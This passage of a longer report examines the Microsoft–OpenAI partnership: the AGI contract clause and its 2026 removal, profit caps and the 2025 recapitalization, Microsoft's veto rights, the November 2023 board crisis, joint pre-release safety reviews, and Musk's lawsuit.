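The disagreement became urgent in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure and needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft withheld it and pressed OpenAI to drop the AGI clause, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information. Altman was suggesting that AGI was close, which Nadella dismissed as hype. Microsoft also wanted rights to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030, while OpenAI wanted to reduce the 20 percent of revenue it paid Microsoft. The two sides discussed replacing AGI in the contract with "artificial superintelligence", a higher threshold.

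In their agreement of 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI kept the AGI threshold but removed its most important consequence, the 2019 exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", so Microsoft would get AGI if OpenAI built it by then.

Reaching AGI would still change other terms of the deal. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Once it did, OpenAI would stop owing Microsoft a share of new revenue, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep the models' weights (their trained parameters) and the code for running them. Its licence would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could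 offer its API outside Azure.

The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer end its payments just by declaring AGI, but it did not make it easier to decide what counts as AGI. Siegler asked who would be on the panel, and how its members could define AGI when the rest of the world, including the companies themselves, could not. The announcement named no members and gave no definition.

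On 27 February 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced an amended agreement that replaced the terms that depended on that definition. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

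Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) also connected the phrase to the clause. This is right for the licence and the payments, but the April announcement does not mention the October term on research methods, so an AGI finding could conceivably still affect those methods.

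The companies did not publish the cap. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) attributes the $38 billion figure to The Information, which cited one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not immediately verify it. At a 20 percent share, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue, more than nine times its 2025 revenue. If its revenue grows fast enough, the payments would end before 2030.

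*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), dated 28 July 2026, almost certainly describes the April agreement rather than a later one, although Malik wrote that the companies had "revised their partnership again". Every term in the article matches April's: the non-exclusive licence through 2032, the capped payments through 2030 and the freedom to use other clouds.

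### Why the companies dropped it

Microsoft and OpenAI said they wanted "flexibility, certainty" and more predictability, and each got some. Microsoft had risked losing its fifth of OpenAI's revenue whenever a panel agreed that AGI had arrived, but AGI can no longer stop the payments. OpenAI gave up that way of ending the payments and got a limit on what it would owe. Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* that OpenAI had hoped for a lower percentage and had told some shareholders to expect one.

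OpenAI's planned share sale made certainty about its costs more valuable, because buyers would find it hard to value a company if a large part of its costs depended on when a panel recognized AGI. The Information reported that the cap could help OpenAI's pitch to investors, and that some executives thought the sale could take place by the end of 2026. Microsoft had reason to help, because OpenAI is likely to need investors' money to pay for all the cloud services it has ordered from Microsoft. Those orders made up 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion cloud backlog, or about $280 billion, according to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

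The companies may also have dropped the clause because nobody could apply the term "AGI". They added a profit test in 2023 and a panel in 2025 without settling what AGI was. But the term had been vague since 2019, so vagueness alone does not explain why they dropped the clause in April 2026.

Analysts at Directions on Microsoft, where Foley works, gave reasons that better explain the end of exclusivity than the end of the AGI terms. Wes Miller thought the new agreement would help distract regulators who worried about Microsoft locking customers in. David Berry pointed to a general move toward using several AI suppliers and said Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI.

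The share sale best explains the timing. Dropping the clause was easy because the October agreement had already given Microsoft rights to any AGI that OpenAI built by 2032, so the clause no longer did what its designers had intended. By April the companies were mostly bargaining over money and exclusivity.

### Microsoft's freedom to build AGI itself

In 2019 the companies presented AGI as a joint project. Neither said that Microsoft might be barred from pursuing AGI on its own, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. OpenAI wrote in the October 2025 announcement that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", which supports the report. It is unclear whether the restriction dated from 2019 or from a later agreement.

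One limit remained. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI had been reached, the resulting models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. These thresholds were far above what developers used to train the leading models of the time.

Microsoft had been trying to reduce its dependence on OpenAI well before that. It developed a family of cheaper models called Phi and hired Mustafa Suleyman, who had run the rival Inflection AI. Suleyman's teams had trouble reproducing OpenAI's models, even though Microsoft had a licence to use them. According to The Decoder, he complained that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations, and OpenAI's selective sharing of information made it hard for Microsoft to understand techniques such as "chain of thought", in which a model works through a problem in steps.

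In November 2025, shortly after the restriction ended, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Microsoft was using its own frontier models to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. Microsoft had also added Claude, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to parts of its AI assistant, Copilot.

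## Who profits and who decides: the test of benefit to everyone

In 2019 OpenAI offered two safeguards to people who would own no part of it or of Microsoft. It capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit, and it let the nonprofit's board put the mission ahead of profit. The cap lasted until October 2025. The board kept its formal powers, but it failed when it tried to use the most important one, the power to fire the chief executive, in November 2023.

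### The profit cap and what replaced it

On 14 July 2019, eight days before the announcement, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, emailed Nadella, Scott and other executives about the cap. She wrote that it was "larger than 90% of public companies", so she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". According to GeekWire, she expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure than from any capped return if OpenAI succeeded.

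OpenAI gave Kahn the same defence as in March, that AGI would be worth many times the cap. Hood's objection applies to a lesser success, in which OpenAI merely becomes one of the world's larger companies and the cap leaves the nonprofit nothing.

The figures stayed private for years. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk v. Altman, set many of them out in January 2026 in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Investors and employees together had to receive a sum "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit got a share of what was left. OpenAI had also moved all its staff and "substantially all" its intellectual property from the nonprofit to the new company. Microsoft negotiated a separate cap each time it invested:

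| Investment | Amount | Most that Microsoft could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

OpenAI had said in 2019 that later investors would get lower multiples, and they did. But the 2023 agreement set the $60 billion cap to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, The Information and The Economist reported the increase in 2023, and OpenAI did not acknowledge it.

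A sum that grows by 20 percent a year doubles in about four years. If the increase applied only to the 2023 investment, as the judge described it, four increases would have raised the $60 billion to $124 billion and Microsoft's total to $156 billion. If it applied to the whole $92 billion, the total would have reached $191 billion. Few companies increase their profits by 20 percent a year for long, so the nonprofit could have waited a very long time for its share.

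In a January 2023 memo, Microsoft president Brad Smith gave the board the $92 billion figure. It equals the sum of the three caps, so it is better read as the most Microsoft could have received than as the target described in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). GeekWire reported that Nadella confirmed the figure in court and said the return could just as easily have been zero.

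The recapitalization of 28 October 2025 removed the caps. Microsoft exchanged its capped claims for ordinary shares amounting to about 27 percent of the new company, and OpenAI valued this stake at approximately $135 billion. By then the old caps would have risen to between $104 billion and $110 billion, depending on how the increase applied. So the companies removed Microsoft's cap at about the time it began to matter. The comparison is rough, because a share price reflects profits expected over many years, while the cap limited money paid out and was still rising.

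The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got 26 percent, according to California Insider. That was worth about $130 billion at the deal's $500 billion valuation. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received nothing until everyone else reached their caps, then all the profits after that. Now it has a claim to about a quarter of the profits from the first dollar, so whether the exchange was good depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns.

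Suppose the caps had stayed at $250 billion in total. If OpenAI paid out $300 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would get $50 billion under the old rules and $78 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $750 billion under the old rules and $260 billion under the new ones. The two arrangements break even at about $338 billion, though the true break-even point is higher because later investors had caps of their own. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares if OpenAI's value rises far enough, but its percentage stake shrinks whenever OpenAI issues shares to new investors. Even so, the Foundation does better than before if OpenAI is moderately successful, and probably much worse if AGI is worth many times what investors are owed, which is the case OpenAI cited in 2019 to defend the cap.

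Hood was right about where Microsoft's money would come from. According to GeekWire, Michael Wetter of Microsoft testified that the partnership had produced about $9.5 billion of direct revenue through March 2025. OpenAI brought in slightly more than that in the quarter to September 2026 alone. These figures are revenue, and Microsoft has spent heavily on OpenAI, so they do not show Microsoft's profit.

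### A veto without a seat on the board

The 2019 investment also gave Microsoft approval rights over what the contract called "Major Decisions". These decisions included changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution, according to a June 2019 internal OpenAI memo described by GeekWire. The memo supports Dario Amodei's account of a provision that let Microsoft block a merger.

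The investors held the approval rights as a group, and a major decision needed the consent of those who had put in a majority of the money. Microsoft had supplied 85 percent of it, and at one point 98 percent, so it could block a major decision, but it could not start one, appoint the chief executive or direct the research.

Wetter stressed these limits. He said in a deposition that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" and "no role, to be super clear", and he testified at the trial that it had never rejected a request for approval. Even if both statements are true, the veto could still matter. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for the recapitalization, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on completing it by the end of the year. Microsoft withheld its approval while it negotiated over the AGI clause and the size of its stake. It never had to refuse, because the delay alone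 put the SoftBank investment at risk.

Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation presumably suited Microsoft, because a capped claim amounts to a larger share of a less valuable company. The two companies settled on a 32.5 percent stake for Microsoft, which new investment then diluted to 27 percent.

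Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), spent 15 months investigating how much control Microsoft had over OpenAI. UK law distinguishes three levels of control: the ability to materially influence a company's policy, the ability to control that policy in practice, and full legal control. The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), its decision of 5 March, that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019. Microsoft acknowledged this during the investigation, which is hard to reconcile with having "no role".

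The CMA described Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's commercial policy as "high" but did not find that it had grown into control, partly because OpenAI had begun to depend less on Microsoft for computing. The CMA therefore could not review the partnership as a merger. It added that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns.

The regulator also found that Microsoft had no right to appoint directors to OpenAI or its nonprofit. Brockman had told Kahn in 2019 that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board. Either Microsoft later gave up that right or Brockman misdescribed it.

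### November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company hours later. The board did not consult Microsoft, the largest investor. Mira Murati, its choice for interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. At that moment the 2019 design worked as OpenAI had described it, because a board with no duty to investors had removed the chief executive without seeking their approval.

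The board's removal of Altman held for four days. By the weekend a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign, Scott wrote to colleagues. On Saturday evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Smith, whose lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. and could file the papers on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, which would cover their pay and the stakes OpenAI had promised them. On Sunday night, after the board had named another interim chief executive, Nadella said publicly that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and members of his team.

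Musk's lawyers called this a coup. Nadella testified that he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave together, and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. Employees did threaten to resign before his public offer, which supports his first point, but the offer made their threats much more credible. Those who might have hesitated to give up valuable stakes could now go to Microsoft, which had the money to replace those stakes, the computers to continue their work and a licence to the technology they had built. The board could still keep Altman out, but it risked losing almost all of the company's staff.

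By Tuesday Altman was negotiating his return and asking Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible directors. Court records at first hid the names, but GeekWire reported them in May 2026 from an unredacted copy of the messages. Scott gave Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong strong no". Nadella objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. That concern is reasonable for a cloud company but has little to do with a charity's duty to humanity.

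The executives did not get everything they wanted. Smith thought Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, was "too risky", but Summers joined the board anyway. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later became a director and was still on the board in May 2026. Nadella pointed out that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's views. Asked why none of the people he suggested had a safety background, he said he did not think safety had been the problem. He wanted directors with enough maturity "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

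Altman returned on 21 November with a new board. The Foundation still appoints the directors of OpenAI's successor company, despite owning only about a quarter of it. Formally, it can still have the chief executive removed, as the board did in 2023. But the staff, with Microsoft's help, quickly reversed that decision, which may discourage another attempt.

### Who checks a model before release

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Microsoft described the process in a document for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a new product. Their teams then wrote up the risks they found, how they measured them and what they did about them, including the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The board reviewed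 this material, and Microsoft separately checked the finished product.

Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through this review, without mentioning that people in India had already been using it. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them and without the joint board's clearance. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of Farrow and Marantz's investigation in The New Yorker. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it.

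Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the Musk trial about the incident. She said that the model was not a huge risk in itself but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Under cross-examination, she accepted that building AGI probably required a lot of money and agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company.

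No one has reported any harm from the India test. It matters because it tested whether the joint board could hold back the partner with the most to gain from a release. Microsoft's licence let it put OpenAI's models in its own products, so a review could delay a release only if Microsoft chose to wait.

The nonprofit's directors had trouble overseeing OpenAI's own releases too. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned about ChatGPT in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Altman described the release as a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about the launch itself. ChatGPT became the product that changed OpenAI's business, though as a preview it may have seemed too modest to need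 the board's attention.

### Musk's lawsuit and the charity's purpose

Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024. He had given it about $38 million, and he argued that he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He claimed that these conditions created a charitable trust, which OpenAI's leaders had breached. OpenAI replied that he had made ordinary donations for its general purposes, which do not create a trust. It also said that Musk had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit company was necessary, and that talks about forming one with him ended when OpenAI refused to give him full control.

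Gonzalez Rogers decided in January 2026 that the dispute should go to trial. Some of the most damaging evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk. The notes are strong evidence of what Brockman was considering but weaker evidence of a settled plan, since OpenAI did not create the capped-profit company until 16 months later, and Altman sent Musk its draft terms in August 2018 but received no reply.

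The judge dismissed two of Musk's claims against Microsoft but let him argue that the company had knowingly helped OpenAI break its duties. She relied partly on Scott's March 2018 email about OpenAI's donors. In it he also wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott explained that he had meant Reid Hoffman, but Hoffman was only one donor, and the explanation reveals little about what OpenAI had promised the others. When Musk's lawyer asked whether Microsoft had checked that the deal complied with nonprofit law, Scott said he did not know, because others handled the legal work. Wetter testified that Microsoft had checked and found "no conditions related to Elon Musk".

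Nadella defended the partnership by telling the jury that it had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world" and given millions of people AI tools. The first claim is true if a charity's size means the value of its shares. Under cross-examination, though, Nadella said he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants, research or open-source technology it had produced. That picture of the nonprofit is plainly wrong for OpenAI's early years, when it employed the researchers and released free software that other laboratories used. It fits the period after 2019 much better, when the staff and technology had moved to the company.

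The Foundation's wealth can benefit the public only as the Foundation spends it. When OpenAI announced the recapitalization, it said the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI. That is a large sum for philanthropy, but it is a promise of future spending, made more than six years after the companies first said that everyone would benefit.

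Musk wanted the court to return OpenAI to nonprofit status, remove Altman and Brockman, and award the nonprofit about $150 billion in damages, according to DW. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury, whose findings guide the judge, concluded that he had sued too late. His unjust enrichment claim had a two-year limit, so it would fail if he had discovered the problem, or had reason to, before August 2022. Musk said he understood it only when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public in 2023. But he had received the draft terms in 2018 and publicly criticized the GPT-3 licence in 2020.

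Microsoft welcomed the verdict. The jury decided the case on timing, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped them. The judge had left Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against him for a second phase of the case.
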